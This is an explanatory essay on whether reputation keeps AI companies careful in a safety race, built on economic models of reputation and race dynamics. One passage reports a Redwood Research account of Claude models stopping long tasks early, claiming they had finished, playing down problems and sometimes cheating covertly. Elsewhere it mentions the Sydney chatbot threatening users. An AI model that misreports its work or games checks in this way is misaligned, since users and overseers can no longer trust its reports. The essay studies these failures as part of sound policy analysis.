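# Whether Reputation Offsets the Safety Cost-Cutting of AI Races

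## What a safety race is and what a reputation is

A safety race is a contest in which being first brings the largest reward and safety work slows a firm down. AI policy researchers use the idea to describe how leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, compete to build and sell the most capable AI systems. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do, until all of them are less safe than they would like. However, a firm that cuts too far may gain a reputation for being unsafe. Customers, staff and investors who hear of leaks, break-ins or accidents can leave for other firms, and a firm that expects this has a reason to be careful. The dispute is over whether that reason is strong enough to offset the pressure to cut safety.

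### Why safety work can cost speed

The trade-off between safety research and a company's other work is clearest in computing power. As the economist Li Gan explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an AI company can use its chips to serve customers, to train stronger models (capability research) or to study how to make models less likely to cause harm (safety research). In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers. More safety research has to come out of one of the other two shares. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), adds that taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not. So a company can do more safety research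 without losing speed if it is willing to serve its customers less well.

Safety staff are also scarce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate is rough, and counting safety roles misses engineers whose ordinary work also makes a product more reliable.

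A company with a finished AI system must also choose whether to release it now or keep testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, notes that a developer who delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. In the model from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), private testing catches an unsafe system only some of the time, whereas release reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the public bears much of the harm if it is not.

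Some safety measures make the product slower or less profitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the examples of a speed limit on self-driving cars and a company's decision not to build a facial recognition system. Safety work may well help a firm build faster or sell more, but the paper's argument requires only that the firm would gain more speed by spending the same money on something else.

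### Why being first may pay

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an AI company that gets ahead early may keep its advantage over latecomers. Customers face switching costs, because an AI assistant that has learned a person's habits, or that a business has built into its own software, is inconvenient to replace. Users show the company what they want when they correct a model or rephrase their questions. The company trains the next version on those exchanges, and the better version attracts more users. The leader's best internal models can also help its engineers build the next ones. And because the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer firms, which may leave no room for a latecomer. Askell and colleagues add that an early firm can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

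When Askell and colleagues wrote, the idea that AI would speed up the development of the next AI was largely conjecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has made it less conjectural. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. These findings don't settle whether the leader keeps the gain, since rivals also have capable models. Still, Anthropic apparently thinks it has a lead worth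 guarding, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that they need to keep producing better models to justify those valuations.

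Being first may be worth less than these arguments suggest. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer, and Askell and colleagues cite scholars who think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. User data may matter less where rivals can get similar data, or where a model soon stops improving with more of it, as Choi and colleagues concede. The race may also have no end, so that whichever firm leads has to keep defending its position. Firms would still have an incentive to hurry, at least while they are close together. But if being first is worth little, there isn't much of a safety race to explain.

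### What a reputation is made of

A firm's reputation is what customers, staff, investors and officials expect of it, based on what they know of its past. A firm that behaves badly in private therefore keeps a good reputation until somebody finds out, and AI makes finding out hard. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers cannot inspect a complex model themselves, just as they cannot judge aviation software. Buyers mostly have to wait for failures, and they learn of the important ones at very different speeds depending on whether the failures concern privacy, security or accidents.

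A firm's privacy record covers what data it keeps, whom it shares that data with, and whether it trains models on conversations that people thought were private. Misuse hurts users and also the relatives, patients and colleagues they write about, who never consented. It happens inside the firm, so employees are usually the first to know. It can take years for everyone else to find out, through an employee who talks, an official investigation or private details that appear where they shouldn't.

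A security record covers whether outsiders can break into the system or misuse it. A firm may notice a break-in within hours or only after months, and its customers generally learn that data was stolen when the firm tells them or when the data goes on sale. Misuse is even harder to link to a firm. Someone who gets a chatbot to write convincing scam letters hurts people who may never have used the product, and the victims cannot tell which company's model wrote the letters, or whether any model did.

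An accident record covers harm that a system causes without an attacker. A programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files knows within minutes. Other accidents show up only as a pattern across thousands of cases, and the person hurt may not be the customer. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that some courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias harms the accused rather than the court that bought the tool. Blame is also easy to misplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that responsibility for one harm may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organization that deployed the application and the person using it.

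The three records partly overlap. A software bug that shows one person another's chats is an accident by its cause and a privacy failure by its effect. Some harms, such as job losses across an economy, appear on no firm's record because no single firm caused them.

### Who can punish a firm

Users can cancel, but the switching costs that reward an early firm also make it harder to leave when that firm lets them down. Business customers matter more because they sign larger contracts, can ask questions before signing, and risk their own reputations when they build on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a mathematical model that competition among such businesses generally raises their own safety spending. The company that supplies the underlying model may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it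 provides.

Staff can resign, turn down job offers or speak in public, and they often see a firm's conduct before outsiders do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, as Mills recounts, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that has become a prominent critic of the race. Investors can sell their shares or ask for a higher return, although they also urge the firm to hurry. Insurers can charge more, exclude certain harms or refuse cover. Officials can award contracts elsewhere and stop taking the firm's assurances on trust.

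A reputational loss is the income a firm loses because others trust it less. It excludes fines, repairs, product changes that officials order, and damages from lawsuits by injured people. If a company pays a customer $1 million in a settlement, and ten other customers read about the case and leave, the reputational loss is the sales lost from those ten customers, while the settlement counts as liability. One event often causes both kinds of loss, so adding them together would attribute some of the law's effect to reputation.

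Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, industry self-regulation, lawsuits and market forces together make failure expensive. A safe industry is therefore weak evidence for the power of reputation alone. By contrast, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties, as Gan notes, so the main consequence for a firm that broke its word might well be lost trust.

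### The terms of the dispute in a market square

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten food stalls share a square. Cleaning a kitchen properly takes the first hour of the morning, and a stall that skips it can open in time for breakfast. If the neighbors are still cleaning, a stall that opens early takes $100 a day in trade from them. If the neighbors open early too, a stall that still cleans loses $100 a day to them. Either way, a stall is $100 a day better off if it skips the cleaning.

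Skipping also adds a 1-in-50 chance each day of poisoning someone. If diners learn which stall was responsible, that stall loses $10,000 in future trade. This is a private loss: it falls only on the firm at fault. But a diner who falls ill two days later, having eaten at three different stalls, may never work out which one to blame. The detection probability is the chance that people discover a failure and correctly pin it on whoever caused it. Suppose it is 1 in 4. The expected private loss from skipping is then

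$10,000 × 1/50 × 1/4 = $50 a day,

which is less than the $100 gain, so the owner skips. Every other owner does the same sum. Once they are all opening early nobody is taking trade from anybody, and each stall has the customers it started with and a dirtier kitchen. Yet an owner who went back to cleaning alone would give up $100 to save $50. Economists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also a race to the bottom. If diners could trace more than half of the poisonings, the expected loss would exceed $100 and the equilibrium would be ten clean kitchens.

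Now suppose word spreads only that the square makes people ill. Visitors stay away, and each of the ten stalls loses $1,000, including the clean ones. This is a shared loss, which falls on all the competing firms, whichever one caused it. At a 1-in-50 chance, the expected loss is $200 a day across the ten stalls, but the careless owner counts only $20 of that, too little to change the decision. Gan treats an AI catastrophe as a shared loss, in which a disaster at any one company destroys what all of them stood to gain, while each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

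Finally, the sick diner infects a colleague who has never been to the square, and the colleague loses a week's wages. This is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers and that the firm does not pay for. Better detection does not help the colleague much unless the stall's customers care what happens to strangers or a court makes the owner pay.

### Three views

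Some hold that reputation keeps racing firms careful, because a firm that expects to keep selling to the same people has more to lose from their distrust than to gain from cutting corners. Others hold that reputation is too weak to do this, because the prize for being first is too large and the loss of trust too small, slow or uncertain. A third view is that a firm can protect its reputation without caring about safety, by whatever means is cheapest, whether safe conduct, good publicity or silence.

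## The case that reputation keeps racing firms careful

In the market-square example, a stall was assumed to lose $10,000 in future trade if diners caught it poisoning people. In the early 1980s, economists explained where such a loss comes from and when it is large enough to keep a seller honest. Their theory is the best foundation for the view that a firm in a race can still have good reason to be careful.

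### Why a trusted firm has something to lose

Klein and Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), describe a market with no courts to enforce promises. Managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge a product until they have used it. A firm could sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones, but only once, because every buyer would hear about it and never come back. The threat of losing those buyers fails to deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products. An honest firm then earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up and does better to cheat.

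To stay honest, a firm must earn a premium, a margin above the costs it could recover by closing down. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for good behavior. A firm loses by cheating when its future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain. Rivals can't easily compete the premium away by cutting prices, because buyers would distrust a promise of high quality at a price too low to keep the seller honest. They compete instead by spending on advertising and expensive storefronts, which serve as collateral because they lose their value if customers leave. Buyers who notice this spending can infer that the firm has something to lose.

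Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) reaches a similar result and adds that the premium repays a firm for building its reputation. A new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones because buyers don't yet know they are good. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), describes a firm's temptation to "milk" its reputation by cutting quality to the minimum, collecting the high price until buyers notice, and then leaving the market.

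For an AI company, the premium could be a higher price, a business contract that would otherwise go to a rival, a researcher who accepts its offer over a better-paid one, or an official who believes its assurances. A company that loses its reputation might lose all of these at once.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a company earns a premium P each year for as long as people trust it, and could save g a year by cutting corners on safety. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that people discover a year's corner-cutting and trace it to the company. If caught, the company loses the premium for good. Let D be the discount factor, the value to the company today of a dollar due next year. A company with D = 0.9 values next year's dollar at 90 cents and the following year's at 81 cents.

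Counting from next year, the premiums of a company that stays honest are worth

D·P + D²·P + D³·P + … = D·P/(1 − D).

A company that cuts corners this year gains g for certain and has a chance d of losing that whole sum. So honesty pays if

g ≤ D·d·P/(1 − D).

The same limit applies to a company that plans to cut corners every year, because it repeats the gamble until somebody catches it.

If P = $10 million, d = 0.2 and D = 0.9, the future premiums are worth $90 million, and a 1-in-5 chance of losing them costs the company $18 million on average. It should turn down any saving smaller than $18 million a year, even though it would probably not be caught cutting corners in any given year. Over five years of corner-cutting, the chance of being caught rises to 67 percent. If D = 0.5, the future premiums are worth only $10 million and the limit drops to $2 million.

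A race can bring D down to 0.5, which no ordinary interest rate would do. Suppose that each year there is a 4-in-9 chance that the race ends and customers' trust stops mattering, perhaps because the winner no longer needs them or the losers have closed. The race then lasts a little over two years on average. The company would value next year's dollar at 90 cents if it were sure to collect it, but it has only a 5-in-9 chance of collecting, so the dollar is worth 50 cents. A company that would have refused to cut corners to save $17 million will now do so to save $3 million, even though its customers are just as watchful and its managers just as honest as before.

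A known finishing date is worse still. Klein and Leffler point out that in the last year firms have no future sales to lose, so they all cheat. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay a premium that year, so firms have no future premium to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If nobody knows which year is last, premiums may still deter cheating. Askell and colleagues similarly note that very fast progress could make AI development resemble a game that companies play only once.

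Defenders of reputation can reply that AI companies don't look like firms about to close. The trillion-dollar valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic only make sense if investors expect profits for many years. Klein and Leffler also note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to protect. If the $10 million premium grew by 5 percent a year, the limit at D = 0.9 would rise from $18 million to about $34 million. And if being first is profitable because early customers stay for years, most of the prize is a stream of future sales, which the winner could lose by becoming known for accidents. This reply is strong for a race to win customers, but much weaker if the prize is a system so powerful that its owner doesn't need customers.

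Detection is a harder problem for those who defend reputation as a safeguard. Klein and Leffler assume that all buyers learn of a firm's cheating by the next period. Shapiro relaxes this assumption and gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. In his model, halving the chance of detection doubles the premium a firm needs to stay honest, and a long delay before buyers notice also raises it. He had already concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

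Reputation protects safety less than it protects ordinary quality, because cutting corners on safety usually causes no failure. Everyone who buys a badly made toaster notices the defect, but a skipped safety test may not matter for years. If only one year of corner-cutting in ten led to a failure that anyone could find, d in the example would be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the limit at D = 0.9 would be $1.8 million. Employees and outside testers can raise the limit again by reporting the skipped test before anything goes wrong.

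A legal minimum standard also makes reputation more effective. As Shapiro explains, a higher standard leaves a firm less to gain by cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to keep it honest. Suppose a company could save $30 million by making every possible safety cut, and its reputation is strong enough to deter cuts that save up to $18 million. Without a legal standard, the company makes the cuts. If the law reliably prevents the worst ones, which account for half of the savings, the company could save only $15 million from the rest, and its reputation is enough to deter them.

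### Applying the theory to AI companies

Askell and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to set out the case for market incentives in AI. If companies know how safe their products are, and buyers can find out either before release or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, then buyers who care about safety will pay less for a risky product or refuse it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the argument, observes that people would not pay much for a car without functioning brakes. An unsafe release also damages the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and burdensome rules. So a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time has a selfish reason to develop AI responsibly.

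Askell and colleagues think that the founders, investors and employees of AI companies care about what their products do to people as well as about profit, and that this concern nearly always favors caution. Treating companies as pure profit-seekers therefore gives a worst case, and they warn that the assumption could be self-fulfilling if companies come to believe it of themselves. They also note that a company far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed.

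Askell and colleagues attribute the drug industry's caution to a combination of rules, lawsuits and market forces. Shapiro's result suggests that the combination works so well because regulators forbid the most tempting shortcuts, leaving a drug maker's reputation to deter only the smaller ones.

The paper mentions two other possible explanations. The best strategy in a technology race may be not to seek a big lead, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive in every industry. Either could apply to AI, which would make the worry about racing less serious, but the paper gives no evidence for them.

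A loss that falls on a whole industry can also push its members to act. OpenAI recounts that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear companies created and funded INPO, a private body that inspects plants and shares its findings across the industry. Each company had a reason to pay for inspections of the others, because their accidents would hurt it too. Airlines benefit in a similar way from governments that investigate every incident. In both cases, though, the firms shared an interest in trust but needed an institution to check each of them.

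Askell and colleagues conclude that these incentives are probably weaker in AI than in other industries, mainly because buyers know too little and outsiders bear much of the harm.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders go further and argue that a firm's good reputation also improves its rivals, an effect they call a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has argued that a firm that does well on safety while staying competitive exerts a "gravitational pull" on the others. Customers and sought-after researchers may prefer such a firm, and regulators can cite it as proof that a precaution is practical. Rivals that want the same customers and recruits then have a reason to copy the firm.

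The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules.

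Some of this happened. When Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy in February, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block requests related to biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for new laws in California, New York and the European Union.

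It is harder to say how much of this was due to Anthropic's example. The British government published its own proposals for "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to officials as much as to a competitor. Publishing a framework also costs a company less than putting the promised safeguards in place.

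Anthropic's review suggests that cost matters a great deal. In May 2025, the company introduced its first set of stricter safeguards alone, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It warns that the next levels may be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that describes protecting models from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is roughly what the repeated-sales condition predicts. A firm can afford a cheap safeguard for the sake of its reputation, and rivals can afford to copy it, but the benefit to its reputation may not justify a safeguard that costs ten times as much.

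In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that such a race is not enough even when it works. He accepts that competition brings some improvements. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, companies hurry to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, the others have to catch up. But he distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from making sure that nobody acts unsafely, which requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices, including those that care least about their reputation for safety. Adler also writes that if AI safety is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast ..." Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

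The delay matters because the danger from AI depends partly on the least careful developer. If four out of five companies protect their models well, a criminal can still use the fifth company's model. Customers who want a careful supplier are better off than if all five companies were careless, but the criminal's victims may not be.

Adler proposes combining the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning legal requirements that apply to everyone. He acknowledges that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that competition is sufficient. Anthropic's position is close to his. Amodei's hopes for the policy included binding rules, and he has since published an essay alongside a proposal for legislation on testing the most advanced models. The two sides differ mainly in how much they expect from competition in the meantime. If Shapiro is right about minimum standards, they also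 disagree less than it might seem, because a legal floor would make it easier for reputation to protect standards above it.

### Whether competition makes models better behaved

A bolder claim is that the race itself has been making AI safer. Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful reasons to make those models aligned, meaning they behave as their developers and users intend.

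Rinehart's evidence comes from Petri, an automated testing tool. One AI model tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior from another in realistic conversations, and a third scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says this gives researchers a number they can work to improve. The scores for misbehavior fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

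Rinehart says little about why competition should have this effect, but the most likely reason is that customers want models that do what they ask. A business will soon stop paying for an assistant that lies about its work or deletes files it was told to keep. The theory of repeated sales fits well here, because the customer is harmed by the fault, knows which model caused it and can buy from someone else next month.

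Competition may not have caused the scores to fall. Companies also have alignment researchers who would do this work anyway, and xAI faces the same competition with a different result. The scores may also overstate the improvement, because once a developer uses a test to guide training, a model can improve more on that test than it does elsewhere.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives some reason to doubt that reputation keeps racing firms careful. It draws on its author's work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long and difficult tasks, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They also played down problems and sometimes cheated without making it clear. The author acknowledges using the models in unusual ways, on tasks that push them to their limits, so a typical programmer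 may see much less of this. Still, these are faults that paying customers dislike, and they remained in products from a company that had described both models as well aligned.

The author expects commercial pressure to fix part of the problem, and gives about a 70 percent chance that these particular faults will be greatly reduced within a year. But the author is skeptical that this pressure will fix work that is hard to check, where human experts disagree and no program can grade the answer. Customers cannot punish a fault that nobody notices. Worse, a developer that trains its models on customers' approval may teach them to make bad work look good. Research on how to keep future AI systems safe is very hard to check, so customers' complaints may do little good there.

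A model that follows its user's instructions perfectly can still hurt people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues give an example from 2018, when Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as drivers, so a company that fixes it for its customers also protects everyone else. Many AI faults are similar. A business that stops its coding assistant from writing insecure software protects the people whose data the software holds, whether or not it intended to.

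Other harms occur when the product does what the customer wants. The paper's example is facial recognition, which a government can use to watch its political opponents. The buyer has no complaint, and preventing misuse may cost more than the seller gains from it. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition partly for this reason. Similarly, a chatbot that writes a persuasive scam letter has satisfied its user. Because customers want models that do as asked, the problem gets worse, and the developer has a commercial reason to refuse such requests only if other customers, employees or officials object.

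Formal work on competition between AI systems has the same limit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way. It finds that the user can still get much of the benefit of an aligned system if some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. The result concerns only the benefit to the user, and if the user is a scammer, serving them better means more harm to others.

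Rinehart's argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice and dislike, and for harms to strangers that come from the same faults. It doesn't cover residual safety, the part of safety that firms neglect because it doesn't help them win customers or the race.

### Which safety work reputation rewards

An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), gives some idea of what residual safety contains. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted safety research into 11 kinds and used their own judgment, not measurements, to assess whether each kind would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

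| Kind of safety research | Papers | What it does for a company's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgments of their answers | 31 | Prevents offensive answers |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Little with most customers, but attracts researchers |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable in unusual situations | 10 | Prevents public embarrassments |
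| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or behavior | 9 | Supports claims of safety, but a failed test can hurt |
| Power-seeking: studying whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | Fairly little while the danger lies in the future |
| Honesty: making models report what they believe | 3 | Builds trust, especially in fields such as medicine |
| Safety by design: building AI in fundamentally safer ways | 2 | Little, since few people follow it |
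| Unlearning: removing dangerous or private knowledge | 2 | Prevents leaks of personal information |
| Model organisms: building small models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Little, and the publicity could backfire |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Little, since it is hard to know whom to blame |
| Control: preventing harm even from a misaligned model | 0 | Little outside a circle of experts |

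Just over half of the papers are about human feedback or robustness, which both protect a company from failures that its users see. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which embarrassed the company at its launch by taking on a personality called Sydney and threatening users. A more robust system would have avoided that.

The count of papers does not establish that reputation decides what companies study. Training on human feedback also makes a model much more useful, so a company would have done plenty of it even with no reputation to protect. Interpretability came second, though most customers never see the results. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that they may reflect the company's particular history and values. The papers may also help Anthropic hire, in which case reputation matters here among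 recruits rather than customers. The count also leaves out unpublished work and describes the companies as they were more than two years ago.

Delaney and colleagues expected the three areas at the bottom of the table, model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, to remain unattractive to companies. Their reasons are close to those in the repeated-sales condition. When several companies' AI systems cause an accident together, it may be impossible to tell who was at fault, so the detection probability is low. Safety by design might benefit a company only in the distant future, which matters little to a company in a hurry. Model organisms research has a different problem, which is that it shows AI can be dangerous. This could alarm the public, encourage new rules, and make a company easier to sue by proving that it knew of a problem.

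A company gains credit from safety evaluations mainly when its models pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore warn that companies have a reason to write tests that are too easy, and that outside testers who depend on these companies for business may too.

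## The case that a race overpowers reputation

The prospect of future sales keeps a firm honest only if it expects to need its customers' trust later. In the best-known models of AI races, the race ends when one team wins, so there are no future sales to protect, and the outcome depends on how careful the winner was. People who think racing overpowers reputation usually start from a model like this and argue that real AI companies resemble it closely enough for the same reasoning to apply.

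### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down point for point. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point, while capabilities can differ by 10. If µ is 0.1, the winner is mostly whoever takes the biggest risk.

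Only the winner's safety level, s, affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much each minds losing to another. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies, which may have low enmity because being first brings only a modest advantage or because a disaster would damage the economy they all depend on.

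The model has no term for reputation. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, whether the team caused it or took every precaution. The model also has no customers, and no small accidents beforehand that could reveal which team is careless.

A race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 shows how safety falls. In this example, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since losing is worth nothing at e = 1, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

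If both teams choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.595 = 0.536. The other team's expected payoff drops to 0.405, so it has a reason to cut as well. Once both are at 0.9, each expects 0.45, and another small cut looks attractive.

The cuts stop when one more would cost a team as much as it gains. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e), so the cut gains it s·e·ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

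s = µ/(e·n).

If µ is at least e·n, where n is the number of teams, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team's equilibrium safety level is s = 1/2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.25. If one team cut safety further, to 0.4, it would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. If it instead raised safety to 0.6, its expected payoff would fall to 0.243. At equilibrium, each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were perfectly safe, but the winner's AI now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

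### Rivals, enmity and information

The equilibrium changes when teams know more. Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety level is then

s = x/(e·n − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, because a weak team has little chance of winning unless it gambles. The more capable team still wins.

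If every team knows every capability, the most capable one also wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, where e is enmity, again capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a safety level of 0.3, which lowers its score to what the second team could reach with no precautions. If the leader were any safer, the second team could overtake it. When enmity is lower, the leader can be safer, because a rival would have to take so much risk to overtake it that the rival would rather lose.

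The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the danger. If µ is 2 instead of 1, the figures in the top row fall to 0, 33 and 42 percent. More teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

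Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. This is compatible with reputation improving safety, because reputation depends on information about who is careless, while the danger in the model comes from information about who is ahead. It is possible to publish one without the other, though a public ranking of AI models that helps customers choose also shows each company how close its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can backfire, because teams that hide their work find it harder to build the trust they would need for an agreement to slow down.

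The model leaves out reputation, so it can't show that reputation is too weak to matter. It shows how far safety could fall without reputation or anything like it, and even then the teams sometimes take every precaution.

### Racing at an expected loss

A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), is closer to the choice that AI companies face. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

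In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows why a firm might do this. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it successfully, a catastrophe would cost every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is

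0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion = −$20 billion.

A firm with no rivals would give up, because it would expect to lose $20 billion by building AGI. But if a rival is certain to build AGI, a firm that drops out still faces a 40 percent chance of losing $200 billion, with no chance of the prize. Its expected loss is then $80 billion, so it would much rather win. A worse catastrophe doesn't change this, because the firm faces the same expected cost from a catastrophe whether it wins or drops out, and that cost cancels out when the two are compared. If the cost to each firm doubled to $400 billion, the firm would expect to lose $100 billion by winning and $160 billion by dropping out, and the difference would still be $60 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar cancellation in a model of when firms deploy AGI.

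Askell and colleagues had already noted that a company might release a winning system it considers worse than no system at all, because it thinks a rival's would be even worse. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. Because a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The article suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Common rules would let them all slow down without losing ground to each other.

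The paper's summary of the model mentions speed, safety, resources and the number of firms, but not loss of trust. The closest thing to reputation is a remark in the UChicago Harris article that causing a catastrophe is "bad for business". But the article immediately adds that the consequences fall on everyone, whichever firm was responsible, so careful firms would suffer too.

Reputation may still play an indirect role. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Rivals have to believe the commitment, and they would presumably be more likely to believe a firm with a record of keeping expensive promises. The relevant reputation is the firm's reputation among its competitors, which may differ from its reputation among customers.

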